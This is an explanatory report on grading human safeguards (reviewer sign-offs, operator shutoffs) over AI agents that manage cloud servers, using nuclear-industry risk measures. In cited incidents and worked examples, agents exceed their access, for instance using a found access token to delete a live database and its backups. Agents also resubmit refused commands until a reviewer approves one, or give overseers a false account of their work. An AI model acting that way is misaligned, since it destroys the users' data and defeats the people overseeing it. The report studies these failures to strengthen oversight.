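# Grading AI Safeguards That Depend on Human Action

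## What a human-dependent safeguard is and what a grade must measure

A human-dependent safeguard reduces harm only if a person notices a problem, decides what to do about it and acts. Requiring an employee to read commands and refuse dangerous ones is such a safeguard, but a filter that blocks them automatically is not. These safeguards matter more now that companies let AI agents change real computer systems. AI agents are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, and a common precaution against their mistakes is to give a person a veto or a switch. Grading that precaution means working out how much protection the person provides, and in which circumstances.

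A company might let an AI agent run the rented cloud servers that hold its website and customer database. The agent starts and stops servers, installs updates and deletes old files. One employee, the reviewer, must approve any command that the company classes as risky, such as deleting a database. Another employee, the operator, watches a dashboard and can shut the agent off. The reviewer provides a sign-off, a person's approval that an AI system's action needs before it can take effect. The operator has a manual shutoff, a control that lets a person stop an AI system while it is running.

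Safety engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries analyse such arrangements one scenario at a time. A failure scenario is one sequence of events from an AI system's error to a specified harm, together with the safeguards that could interrupt it. At the server company, one scenario begins when the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and issues a command to delete it. The reviewer approves the command, the data disappear and customers can no longer place orders. Severity is the size of the harm if the scenario runs to its end, here the lost orders plus the cost of rebuilding the data.

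The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. Suppose that the agent wrongly tries to delete live data five times a year and that the reviewer lets one in ten of these commands through. The reviewer's probability of failure on demand is 0.1, and the company loses data 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. If each loss costs $200,000, the sign-off cuts the expected yearly loss from $1 million to $100,000.

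Credit is the reduction in risk that an analyst may claim for a safeguard, and it can be smaller than the reduction the analyst believes the safeguard provides. Suppose the reviewer has faced six bad commands and caught them all. A reviewer who misses four in ten would still catch six in a row about one time in twenty, so this record cannot support a claim of one miss in a hundred. These measures were developed for valves, alarms and control rooms. Applying them to a person who reviews an AI agent's commands is an analogy, and it is imperfect mainly because a person's failure rate, unlike the fairly steady rate of a valve, changes with the workload, the screen and the time available.

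### Preventing an action and stopping one

The sign-off holds the command while the reviewer reads, so it doesn't matter whether the deletion would take seconds or hours. With the shutoff, however, the agent is already acting when the first warning appears on the operator's dashboard, and every minute of hesitation can add to the damage.

The sign-off has a different drawback, since it needs a person's attention for every command it covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. It recommends combining approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, with the amount of human attention depending on the action's risk and reversibility.

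People can also do more than approve, refuse or shut down. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by the kind of process they interrupt. In a continuous process, such as a car parking itself, a person can pause the car while children pass, take over the steering, or change a setting such as how far from an obstacle the car turns. With separate decisions, such as a stock-control system's orders, a person can reject an order, change its quantity or adjust the threshold that triggers it. Herrmann distinguishes these interventions from an emergency stop because they are temporary and leave the system able to carry on. This matters for a grade because an operator who can pause an agent with little disruption will probably do so on weaker evidence than one who can only shut down the whole service.

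Some human work happens well before or after the action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found four forms of oversight: setting limits before handing over a task, planning jointly with the agent, watching it and stopping it mid-run, and reviewing the output afterwards. Later review protects only to the extent that someone can still reverse the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent's request for permission after it has taken an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

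Laws and research papers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. It uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. The paper also recognises an active kind of oversight, in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong.

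At the server company, the sign-off is a control. The operator who watches the dashboard performs active oversight and can act on what they see by using another control, the shutoff. An auditor who reads last month's logs performs passive oversight, which may prevent a deletion next month but does not reduce the risk in a scenario that has already ended.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "human oversight" more broadly, to include both monitoring and intervening, and defines its effectiveness as how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. A grade should use the same measure. Manheim and Homewood's division is still useful for deciding whose work can count towards the grade in a given scenario.

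### The steps every human safeguard needs

A successful rescue from an AI system's error takes several steps in sequence. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and they list the conditions that monitoring and intervention depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give almost the same order (detect, understand, decide, intervene) in explaining why an off switch may not be enough against a large AI failure. Six requirements follow from these accounts and Manheim and Homewood's work on the limits of supervision.

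1. A signal. Evidence of the error has to reach the person. A reviewer who sees only the agent's plan to "clean up unused storage" cannot catch a wrong database name buried in one command, a weakness of plan approval that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also points out.
2. A person who notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue": users who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve.
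3. A correct judgement. The reviewer may read the database name and still not realise that it holds live customer data. People also agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before they have formed their own. Errors run in the other direction too, since an operator who shuts the agent off over a false alarm causes an outage for nothing.
4. Authority. The person needs permission to act and the practical freedom to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system, and yet find stopping it very hard because essential services depend on it and no workable alternative exists.
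5. A working control. The switch must reach whatever is doing the harm. Shutting off one copy of an agent may leave others running, and other software may already have acted on its output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, particularly where their actions are irreversible.
6. Enough time. Manheim and Homewood call the problem a speed mismatch: the harm arrives sooner than a person can understand the situation and react.

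Each requirement is necessary, so strength in five of them cannot make up for the absence of the sixth. The arithmetic is a product. Write p₁ for the chance that the signal arrives, p₂ for the chance that the person notices it once it has arrived, and so on, each figure assuming that the earlier steps went well. Then

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

and the probability of failure on demand is one minus that product. If every step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 74% of the time and fails on roughly one demand in four. If any step has no chance of succeeding, the product is zero, however alert or well trained the person may be. Time sits a little awkwardly at the end of the list, because it limits all the other steps: minutes that the operator spends understanding an alarm are no longer available for reaching the switch.

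An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 illustrates how little a reviewer's skill can matter if the request for approval never arrives. Gizmodo, relaying a Financial Times report based on anonymous employees, said the 13-hour outage began when Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, set out to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but the engineer involved reportedly had broader permissions. Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. A company spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role carried broader permissions than expected.

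The two sides dispute the cause, but both say there was an approval step and that an engineer's permissions were too broad. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. Grading only how carefully Amazon's reviewers read Kiro's requests would have missed the weakness.

### What a grade combines

A grade for a human-dependent safeguard has to combine three quantities. The first is the risk removed, which is the harm a company should expect without the safeguard minus the harm it should expect with it. Engineers express a safeguard's share in the total through ratios called importance measures. The second is the exposure time, which is how long a failure lasts, including the time to repair it. This matters because a safeguard can stop working long before anyone needs it. For example, if a colleague switches on automatic approval while the reviewer is on leave and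 forgets to switch it off, nothing looks wrong until a dangerous command goes through. The third is the credit for the human action in each scenario, within whatever limits an engineering standard sets.

A safeguard has to be credited separately for each scenario, because the same person with the same switch can be very effective in one and useless in another. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the time to harm, which is the interval between the start of a failure and the point at which stopping it no longer prevents the harm. The table shows how this applies to the server company.

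| Failure scenario | Credit for the reviewer's sign-off | Credit for the operator's shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits a mistaken command to delete the live database, and the deletion would take seconds | Possible, because the command waits for approval | None, because the data vanish before the operator can react |
| The agent sends the same deletion directly to the cloud provider, using a password it found in a file | None, because no request reaches the reviewer | None, because the data vanish before the operator can react |
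| The agent starts a few unneeded servers every hour with routine commands, and the bill becomes serious after two days | Little or none, because no single command looks risky | Possible, if an alarm reaches the operator on the first day |

A real incident closely resembles the deletion with a found password. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database to a coding agent. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion through the programming interface that software uses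 to give Railway instructions. The interface deleted data immediately, with no undo option. Railway's dashboard, which people use, delayed the same deletion for 48 hours and let the customer cancel it.

Railway recovered the data and has since given the programming interface the same 48-hour delay. Before that change, an employee who discovered the next morning that the database was missing could not have cancelled the deletion, even with correct judgement and full authority, so cancellation deserved no credit as a safeguard. With two days to act, the same employee has a real chance of success, although someone must still notice the loss and know where to find the undo. Railway made the safeguard better without changing anything about the people it depends on. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends the same approach more widely, through drafts, dry runs and recycle bins that keep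 an agent's actions reversible for as long as the task permits.

As of October 2026, no single scale for grading human-dependent safeguards appears to be generally accepted in AI. Manheim and Homewood describe the metrics for meaningful oversight as rudimentary and suggest, as a stopgap, multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. A safeguard that covers 90% of an agent's actions, detects 80% of the failures among them and leads to a repair for half of the failures it detects would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. This score is quick to calculate, but because it averages across scenarios, it can hide a fast-moving one in which the safeguard never works.

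Manheim and Homewood also propose a five-level maturity model, adapted from one by Microsoft. Teams on the lowest level use controls without measuring them or knowing how they address the risks. Teams on the highest level publish their risks and mitigations before any use, even internal, and keep watching for new risks. These levels rank an organisation's practice, but they don't measure how likely a particular operator is to stop a particular failure.

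Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who monitors what and who may intervene, and they tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that neither of two official overseers would take responsibility. That finding is useful, but the template produces a description without a score. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that shape the capacity to intervene, including the ability to locate the harmful process and the availability of a fallback, and they state that their expression is not a calibrated index. An analyst who wants a number for the reviewer or the operator has to borrow the method from nuclear and process safety.

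## Calculating how much risk a human safeguard removes

The simplest tool to borrow is a severity scale, which sorts harms into a few ordered grades. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, grades harms from negligible to catastrophic. AI researchers have also built their own scales. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to read the record of an agent's run, rate each error from 0 to 10 and explain the rating. The researchers then convert the numbers to low, medium or high. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates kinds of failure on four criteria: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and how easily someone could detect the failure before it did harm. The paper presents its ratings as illustrative judgements, not validated scores.

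When the aim is to grade a person as a safeguard, the severity rating should leave out autonomy and ease of detection. An agent that has to wait for a reviewer is less autonomous and easier to catch, so including these factors lowers the severity rating of its failures. If the analyst then also credits the reviewer for catching failures, the same protection counts twice.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

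Engineers who want to rank failures as well as harms often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways each part of a system could fail, trace the causes and effects of each failure, and look for ways to prevent it. They usually also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence, and detection. The severity score is higher for greater harm, the occurrence score for more frequent failures, and the detection score for failures that are harder to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team works first on the failures with the highest numbers.

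*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to a model whose training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood of occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low because the deception is hard to see. For software agents, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes an automated version that multiplies severity by probability and exposure, with grades calibrated to MIL-STD-882E. Only failures in the top two severity levels go to a human reviewer. This saves the reviewer time, but a serious failure never reaches a person if the software grades it below those levels.

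FMEA can be useful without any scores. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, examine an invented airport where an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They ask how each exchange of information between the system and the controller could fail. For example, the controller may not be able to understand a recommendation in the time available. They find that the controller may then start to ignore the system altogether, or follow its advice without understanding it. Possible causes include unusual data and recommendations that change with every small change in the input. An analyst grading human safeguards needs to trace failures to their effects and causes in this way, because doing so produces the failure scenarios used in later calculations.

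The scores are less helpful because a human safeguard enters the method mainly through the detection score, which leaves out the person's authority and time to act. The severity of an error may also be a poor guide to whether a person will notice it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested AI agents, not people, as detectors of faulty tools, and found that visibility mattered more than severity. The agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of their apparent detections may have been false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. A human reviewer faces a similar difficulty with a plausible but wrong database name.

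### Why multiplying scores can misrank failures

Severity and occurrence scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The table shows what can go wrong, using two invented failures at the server company from the previous section.

| Failure | Severity score | Occurrence score | Detection score | Product of scores | Expected yearly loss |
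|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a live database | 8 ($1 million) | 3 (once a year) | 5 (half get through) | 120 | $500,000 |
| The agent starts unneeded servers | 4 ($10,000) | 7 (ten times a year) | 5 (half get through) | 140 | $50,000 |

The unneeded servers get the higher product, although the deletions cost ten times as much. Moving from 4 to 8 on the severity scale doubles the product but multiplies the loss by 100. Adding the scores is little better, because both failures then score 16. Neither the sum nor the product reflects that four steps represent a factor of 100 on this severity scale but a factor of ten on the occurrence scale.

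A similar problem affects a rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), which scores an agent's actions from 3 (certainly no risk) down to 0 (likely severe risk). A "likely mild" risk and a "possible severe" risk both score 1. Suppose "likely" means a 50% chance and "possible" a 5% chance, and a mild harm costs $1,000 and a severe one $1 million. The expected losses are then $500 and $50,000. The shared score may matter little when researchers compare agents, but a company that used it to choose which commands need human approval would treat these two risks alike.

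Different people also give the same failure different scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews recent attempts to reduce this subjectivity with machine learning. It lists inconsistent scores as a weakness of the tools built on language models and concludes that people still have to check them.

### From scores to scenario risk

The arithmetic works properly when the analyst replaces scores with quantities. For one failure scenario,

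scenario risk = f × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × S,

where f is the number of times a year that the scenario starts, each q is the probability of failure on demand of a safeguard that could interrupt it, and S is the severity. Each q has to be the chance that a safeguard fails when the earlier ones have already failed, which dependence can make much higher than its usual failure rate. A safeguard that cannot help in a scenario gets no credit there, so its q is 1. Total risk is the sum over all scenarios.

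Two ratios then describe how much of the total depends on a particular safeguard:

risk achievement worth = total risk if the safeguard always fails ÷ total risk as it stands

Fussell-Vesely importance = risk from scenarios in which the safeguard fails ÷ total risk as it stands

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would increase without the safeguard. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of today's risk that comes from the safeguard failing.

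In this invented example, the server company faces two kinds of agent error, fast and slow, and each starts ten times a year. An automatic filter misses 10% of the bad commands, and the reviewer mistakenly approves 20% of those that pass the filter. With a fast error, the company loses $1 million within seconds, too quickly for the operator's shutoff to help. With a slow error, the company would lose $10 million over several days, and the shutoff fails 10% of the time.

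Fast scenario: 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 million = $0.2 million a year

Slow scenario: 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million = $0.2 million a year

The total is $0.4 million a year. To find the risk achievement worth of the sign-off, the analyst changes its failure probability from 0.2 to 1 in both scenarios. Each scenario then costs $1 million a year, so the total rises to $2 million, five times the current total. Changing the shutoff's failure probability from 0.1 to 1 affects only the slow scenario. Its cost rises to $2 million a year, which brings the total to $2.2 million.

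| Safeguard | Total risk if it always fails | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance | Yearly loss it prevents now | Further yearly loss a perfect version would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | $2.0 million | 5 | 1.0 | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Shutoff | $2.2 million | 5.5 | 0.5 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |

The sign-off has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1.0 because, in this model, the company loses money only if the reviewer has missed something. The shutoff's importance is 0.5 because only the slow scenario counts towards it. In the fast scenario, the shutoff has no chance to work, so improving it would save nothing.

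### Why the two measures disagree

Risk achievement worth puts the shutoff first, and Fussell-Vesely importance puts the sign-off first. A formula that connects the measures explains the difference. If a safeguard has the same failure probability q wherever it can act, then

risk achievement worth = 1 + Fussell-Vesely importance × (1 − q) ÷ q.

For the sign-off this gives 1 + 1.0 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and for the shutoff 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5. The fraction (1 − q) ÷ q is the number of successes for each failure, which is four for the reviewer and nine for the operator. The operator can help with only part of the risk but rarely fails, so risk would rise a lot if the shutoff stopped working. The reviewer fails more often and takes part in every scenario, so better reviewing would reduce risk more than a better shutoff would.

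Risk achievement worth is therefore better for deciding what to protect. If both employees want the same week off, or a software update might disable either control, the company should worry slightly more about the shutoff. Fussell-Vesely importance is better for deciding what to improve. Halving the reviewer's miss rate to 0.1 saves $0.2 million a year, while halving the shutoff's failure rate to 0.05 saves $0.1 million. The company would still have to compare those savings with the cost of each improvement.

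In this case, a small increase in the shutoff's failure probability would change the ranking by risk achievement worth. If that probability were above 0.12, the sign-off would rank first on both measures. Few companies could confidently tell 0.10 from 0.12, so an analyst should treat scores of 5 and 5.5 as a tie.

### How US nuclear regulators use the measures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a related problem when the owner of a nuclear plant wants to change what its operators do, such as having a person start a pump that used to start automatically. The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764, revised in 2007) sets out four screening steps for deciding how closely staff should examine the operator's task. The steps below are for permanent changes; for temporary ones, staff also consider how long the change will last.

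The screening begins with the whole change, equipment and people together. The main measure of risk is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core. A risk analyst subtracts the present frequency from the frequency with the change in place. Regulatory Guide 1.174 puts an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) a year in Region III, an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ in Region II, and anything larger in Region I, where the NRC will probably refuse the change. The guide calls these boundaries "indicative values only". If a change also affects the chance of a large early release of radioactive material, the analyst makes a similar calculation with stricter limits.

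Screening continues even if a change raises total risk only slightly, because better equipment in the same package of changes may hide the effect of a risky human task. The calculation also relies on an estimate of how often the operator will fail, which may be too optimistic, especially if the owner is replacing a proven automatic device with a person. An AI company that wants to remove a filter because it trusts its reviewers may make a similar mistake. In the invented example, removing the filter would raise the expected loss from $0.4 million to $4 million a year, even if the reviewer and the operator performed as before.

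The analyst next sets the human error probability for the action to 1.0, as if the operator failed every time, and recalculates the core damage frequency. This gives the risk achievement worth. The analyst also calculates the Fussell-Vesely importance. Level I, the most thorough review, starts at roughly 10⁻⁴ core-damage events per reactor-year, and Level II at roughly 10⁻⁵. In an earlier version of the guidance, NRC traced the higher boundary to the Commission's safety-goal policy. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶, these boundaries correspond to a risk achievement worth of about 100 for Level I and about 10 for Level II. NUREG-1764 gives the Fussell-Vesely boundaries only as curves on a graph. If the two measures give different levels, the stricter one applies. The analyst treats a group of dependent actions as a single action.

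Risk achievement worth multiplied by the present total risk equals the total risk with the action failed, so the operator's estimated error rate does not affect the comparison with these boundaries. In the invented example, if the shutoff's failure probability is 0.2 instead of 0.1, total risk rises from $0.4 million to $0.6 million and risk achievement worth falls from 5.5 to about 3.7, but their product is still $2.2 million. Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. As the NRC staff point out, an error in the estimate moves the two measures in opposite directions, so one bad estimate is less likely to put an action in the wrong level.

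The NRC added Fussell-Vesely importance partly to identify actions that risk achievement worth would miss. If an analyst gives an operator no credit, the error probability in the model is already 1.0. Setting it to 1.0 to calculate risk achievement worth therefore changes nothing. The result is 1 however much of the risk involves the operator's task, but Fussell-Vesely importance can still be high.

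The staff then consider what the calculation left out. They ask whether the task has caused problems before, whether it gives operators a new responsibility or less time, and whether the displays, procedures or training have changed. They also look at teamwork, skill, communication and working conditions such as noise. If several answers are worrying, they usually raise the review by one level. If the task has barely changed and is easy to perform, they can lower it by one level. Before lowering it to Level III, their checks include whether failing at the task could itself start an accident. The same questions could be asked about a person who reviews an AI's commands. A new agent that sends three times as many requests would be a reason to raise the level, even if the analyst had no data on how the extra work affects the reviewer.

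The last step combines the results. A Region I change that affects only human actions goes straight to a Level I review, unless the NRC has already rejected it. For the other changes, the recommended level of review depends on the importance calculation and the qualitative judgement, as follows.

| Level from the importance measures | Judgement lowers it | Judgement leaves it alone | Judgement raises it |
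|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | Level II | Level I | Level I |
| Level II | Level III | Level II | Level I |
| Level III | Level III | Level III | Level II |

A Level I review covers staffing, displays, procedures, training, the division of work between people and machines, tests of the operators' performance, and a plan for monitoring that performance later. Level II covers similar subjects in less detail. At Level III, the staff mostly confirm that the action belongs at that level.

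The NRC's cooling system example shows how the steps can give different results. In boiling-water reactors, operators start a system that cools the suppression pool, a large body of water that absorbs steam and heat from the reactor. Making that system more reliable lowers the plant's risk, so the change as a whole falls in Region III. But the operators' action has a very high risk achievement worth in most of these reactors, which points to Level I. The staff may still choose Level II if the action is simple, the operators have plenty of time, and their training and displays support it well.

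These levels measure how much depends on a person, and so how carefully someone should check the person's task. They do not measure how well the person performs, so an operator who almost never fails and one who often fails can both need a Level I review.

### What carries over to AI

Researchers have tried severity scales and FMEA on AI agents, but nobody appears to have published a NUREG-1764 screening of a person who approves an agent's commands or shuts an agent off. Setting the person's failure probability to 1.0 is easy to do for AI agents, since it requires only a list of scenarios and an estimate for each of the other safeguards. The numerical boundaries in NUREG-1764 come from a national policy on reactor accidents, so an AI company would have to set its own by deciding what loss is serious enough to justify a thorough review. If the server company chose $1 million a year, both the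 sign-off and the shutoff would qualify, since the failure of either would bring the total to at least $2 million.

A company may find the difference between two risks more useful than their ratio. NRC's *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (2000), the forerunner of NUREG-1764, subtracted the risk with the change in place from the risk assuming the operator's action fails, so the staff could compare the human action and the whole plant change on the same graph. In the invented example, subtraction shows that the sign-off removes $1.6 million of risk and the shutoff removes $1.8 million.

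Many AI companies will not have a risk model. The NRC staff have two fallbacks when a plant owner submits no risk figures. A risk analyst can make a rough estimate by asking whether failure of the action would remove one of several backups, a complete system, or an entire safety function. Staff without an analyst can consult lists of operator actions that have proved important at other plants. The NRC warns that these lists are not always cautious enough, and that an action may be important even if it is not listed. An analyst could ask the questions about backups for an AI agent today, but companies would have to analyse and compare many systems before they could compile similar lists.

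### The objection that AI failures are not random

A calculation with fixed probabilities suits equipment that breaks at random and at a steady rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI does not fail this way, so FMEA and similar hardware methods do not suit it. Engineers can measure how often a type of component fails and how long a repair takes, but software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, that remains until someone corrects it. Machine learning adds another difficulty because developers design how a model learns but do not directly design what it learns. Khlaaf also objects that FMEA examines components separately, so it misses failures that arise when they interact. Larwood and colleagues partly avoid that problem by starting with the interactions.

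The objection also applies to the person's failure rate, which depends partly on what the agent does. Suppose the server company's approval screen cuts off long commands, and the reviewer misses a bad command exactly when the database name is cut off. If this happens to one bad command in five, the reviewer's failure probability is 0.2, as in the invented example. Then an update makes the agent write longer commands, and the screen cuts off the name in every bad one. The failure probability rises to 1.0, although the reviewer is as careful as before.

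An agent that rewrites every refused command and submits it again can have a similar effect, because the reviewer has to catch every version. If the reviewer has a 0.2 chance of missing each version, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. An analyst who counted the five attempts as one demand on the reviewer would understate the risk by more than a factor of three.

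Systematic failures can still have a measurable frequency, because the conditions that trigger them occur only in some cases. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in simulated business workflows, found a particular disclosure failure in 70 of 90 episodes (77.8%). The number of episodes determines how precise that estimate is for the tested workflows and models, but the result is weak evidence about a company with other workflows. Khlaaf's proposed framework still uses probability, multiplying the probability of a hazard by its severity, but only after the analyst has specified the system's intended operating conditions. She also accepts that it is hard to set a tolerable level of risk for AI because its new kinds of failure are hard to quantify. An analyst who uses a failure probability for a reviewer should therefore state which agent, commands and screen it came from, and estimate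 it again when any of them changes.

### Testing the reply that bounds are enough

One reply to Khlaaf's objection is that many decisions do not need an exact probability. An analyst can use the worst possible value and see whether the decision changes. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC accepts that "bounding risk calculations may be adequate" for some applications. NUREG-1764 takes the same approach by setting the operator's error probability to 1.0.

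The reply works well for some choices in the invented example. If the company can tolerate a loss of $2.5 million a year, it can assume that the shutoff always fails, because the loss would then be $2.2 million. If the shutoff fails with probability q, it prevents $2 million × (1 − q) in losses a year, so an operator who costs $300,000 a year is worth paying for as long as q is below 0.85. For that decision, the company only needs evidence that the operator succeeds more than 15% of the time, and it doesn't matter much whether the true failure rate is 0.1 or 0.3.

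A stricter limit removes this advantage. If the company can tolerate only $0.5 million a year, the shutoff must fail no more than 15% of the time. Assuming the worst then shows that the company needs the operator, but not that the operator is good enough. To show that, the company needs an actual estimate of the operator's reliability.

The worst case for one safeguard also depends on the figures for the others. Setting only the sign-off to 1.0 adds $1.6 million to the yearly risk, and setting only the shutoff to 1.0 adds $1.8 million. Setting both to 1.0 brings the total to $11 million, not the $3.8 million found by adding the two increases to the existing risk, because the slow scenario then loses both of its human safeguards. This could happen if the agent gave the reviewer and the operator the same false description of its work. If the filter always failed too, the total would be $110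 million. An analyst who doubts the probabilities should therefore test combinations of failures, especially when one cause could produce them all.

Frequency is harder to bound than probability, which cannot exceed 1, because the number of bad commands has no built-in limit. If the agent made 100 errors of each kind a year instead of ten, every loss in the example would be ten times as large. A company can limit how many risky commands an agent may submit, but this bounds the frequency only if the agent cannot get around the limit.

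No bound covers a scenario that the analyst has left out. Suppose that once in ten years the agent finds a password, as it did in the PocketOS case, and causes a $10 million loss that neither the filter nor the two employees can stop. This raises the total risk from $0.4 million to $1.4 million a year. The risk achievement worth of the sign-off drops from 5 to about 2.1, and that of the shutoff from 5.5 to about 2.3, because neither safeguard reduces the added risk, which is now most of the total. The losses they prevent, $1.6 million and $1.8 million a year, stay the same. Reporting those amounts alongside the ratios makes the comparison between the two safeguards more robust, but the company would still underestimate its total risk until someone noticed the missing scenario.

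## Calculating the effect of how long a failure lasts

The yearly figures for the server company are based on each safeguard staying in the same condition all year. But someone can disable a shutoff by mistake in March and not find out until June. To account for time, an analyst has to separate three durations: how long a safeguard is broken, how long a harmful event continues before someone stops it, and how long the harm takes to undo.

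Suppose the operator's shutoff has been broken for 60 days when the agent starts corrupting customer records. A colleague notices and cuts the agent's network connection after three hours, and the company then needs a week to rebuild the records. More frequent tests could have shortened the 60 days of extra risk, a faster alarm could have shortened the three-hour reaction time, and better backups could have shortened the week of lasting damage.

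### How long a safeguard stays broken

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts who work out how serious a fault at a nuclear plant was, has detailed rules for estimating exposure time. The rules were written for pumps, valves and generators, and nobody appears to have published a study applying them to a person who supervises an AI agent. They start with t, the time from when the equipment last worked, in either a scheduled test or a real emergency, to when it failed or someone found the fault.

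| What the investigation shows | Exposure time | Possible case at the server company |
|---|---|---|
| The fault began when someone last used the equipment | t + repair time | After a drill, the operator forgets to reconnect the shutoff |
| Nobody can identify the cause | t + repair time | The shutoff doesn't respond, and the relevant logs are missing |
| The cause is reasonably clear and did not arise at the last use, but the starting date is unknown | t/2 + repair time | One of several network changes cut the shutoff off from the agent, and nobody knows which |

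If the fault is equally likely to have started at any moment in the period t since the last success, it lasted t/2 on average. Analysts can use t/2 only after people who know the equipment have investigated thoroughly. Otherwise they must assume the fault lasted for all of t, so a company that keeps poor records gets a worse result. AI companies may often be able to determine the duration more accurately than either rule does, because an access log can show exactly when someone changed a permission.

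Repair time runs from the discovery of the fault until the equipment has passed a test after the repair. If the server company restores the operator's permission but nobody tests the switch, the repair is unfinished. The NRC doesn't count repair time while a plant is shut down if the fault matters only when the plant is running. By the same reasoning, a company that pauses its agent as soon as it finds that the shutoff switch doesn't work adds no exposure during the repair.

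A different rule covers equipment that wears out only while it runs. In the handbook's example, a component runs for four hours a month and fails after 36 hours of use. In the risk model, the component usually has to work for 24 hours. For the last six months before it failed, it had no more than 24 hours of running left, so the NRC counts six months of exposure. A monitoring program that slowly fills its memory could fail in the same way, passing a short test every month but crashing partway through an agent error that lasts three days.

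The NRC usually caps exposure at one year, even for a design flaw that has existed since the plant was built, and analysts mention the longer period in words. The cap makes it easier to compare faults on a yearly scale, but it can hide losses. If the server company's shutoff never worked during three years of use, the expected extra loss is $5.4 million, but the capped figure is $1.8 million.

### How often to test a shutoff

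A broken shutoff adds $1.8 million a year to the company's expected loss, or about $4,900 a day. Suppose the company tests the shutoff every 90 days, a fault is equally likely to start on any day, and a repair takes two days. A fault then goes undetected for 45 days on average, so the shutoff is out of service for an average of 47 days. This adds $1.8 million × 47 ÷ 365, or about $232,000, to the expected loss. With a weekly test, the average falls to 5.5 days and the added loss to about $27,000.

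| Time between tests | Expected exposure | Expected cost of one fault | Cost if the fault began at the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 47 days | $232,000 | $454,000 |
| 30 days | 17 days | $84,000 | $158,000 |
| 7 days | 5.5 days | $27,000 | $44,000 |
| 1 day | 2.5 days | $12,000 | $15,000 |

The last column matters for safeguards that people operate, because a person can easily leave something switched off after a drill. Daily tests help less than a reader might first expect from the table, because most of the remaining exposure is repair time. At that point, a spare shutoff or a faster repair would help more.

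These are costs per fault, so the value of testing also depends on how often faults occur. If the shutoff breaks once every two years on average, weekly tests save about $102,000 a year compared with tests every 90 days. Weekly testing requires about 48 more tests a year, so it is worth doing if each test costs less than roughly $2,100, including any interruption to the agent's work.

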